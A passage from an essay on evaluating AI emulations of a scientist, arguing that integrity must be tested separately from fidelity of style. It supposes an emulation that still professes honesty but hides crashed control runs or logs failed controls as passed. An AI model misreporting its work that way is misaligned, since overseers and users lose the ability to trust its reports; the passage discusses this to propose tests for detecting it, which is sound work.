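The third premise requires a match only in the respects that matter. If the emulation begins to write long sentences, its results are no less honest. Christiano's block-stacking example illustrates the same point, since people want the robot to stack slowly, which the person never does. An emulation can therefore score low on fidelity and still do good work.

An overall agreement of 70% doesn't show whether the differences are serious. Okerlund might not mind if the other 30% consists of equally sensible choices about which experiment to run first, but a much smaller percentage would be too much if it consisted of failed controls that the emulation recorded as passed. Someone has to look at the decisions and judge which of them matter, preferably before seeing how the emulation performs.

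Integrity is also hard to separate from small decisions. Okerlund's honesty as a scientist consists largely of acts like reporting that the third control run crashed when the other two came out as she hoped. An emulation could keep her general commitment to honesty, and repeat it whenever someone asked, but stop reporting crashed runs.

Developers would therefore have to test integrity separately from traits like prose style, and at several points in the run. They could give copies of the emulation a result that makes weeks of its work worthless, and check whether the copies disclose this in their next report. Passing at step 1 would be evidence only about step 1. If the copies still reported such results plainly at step 1,000, it would matter very little that they no longer wrote like the person.
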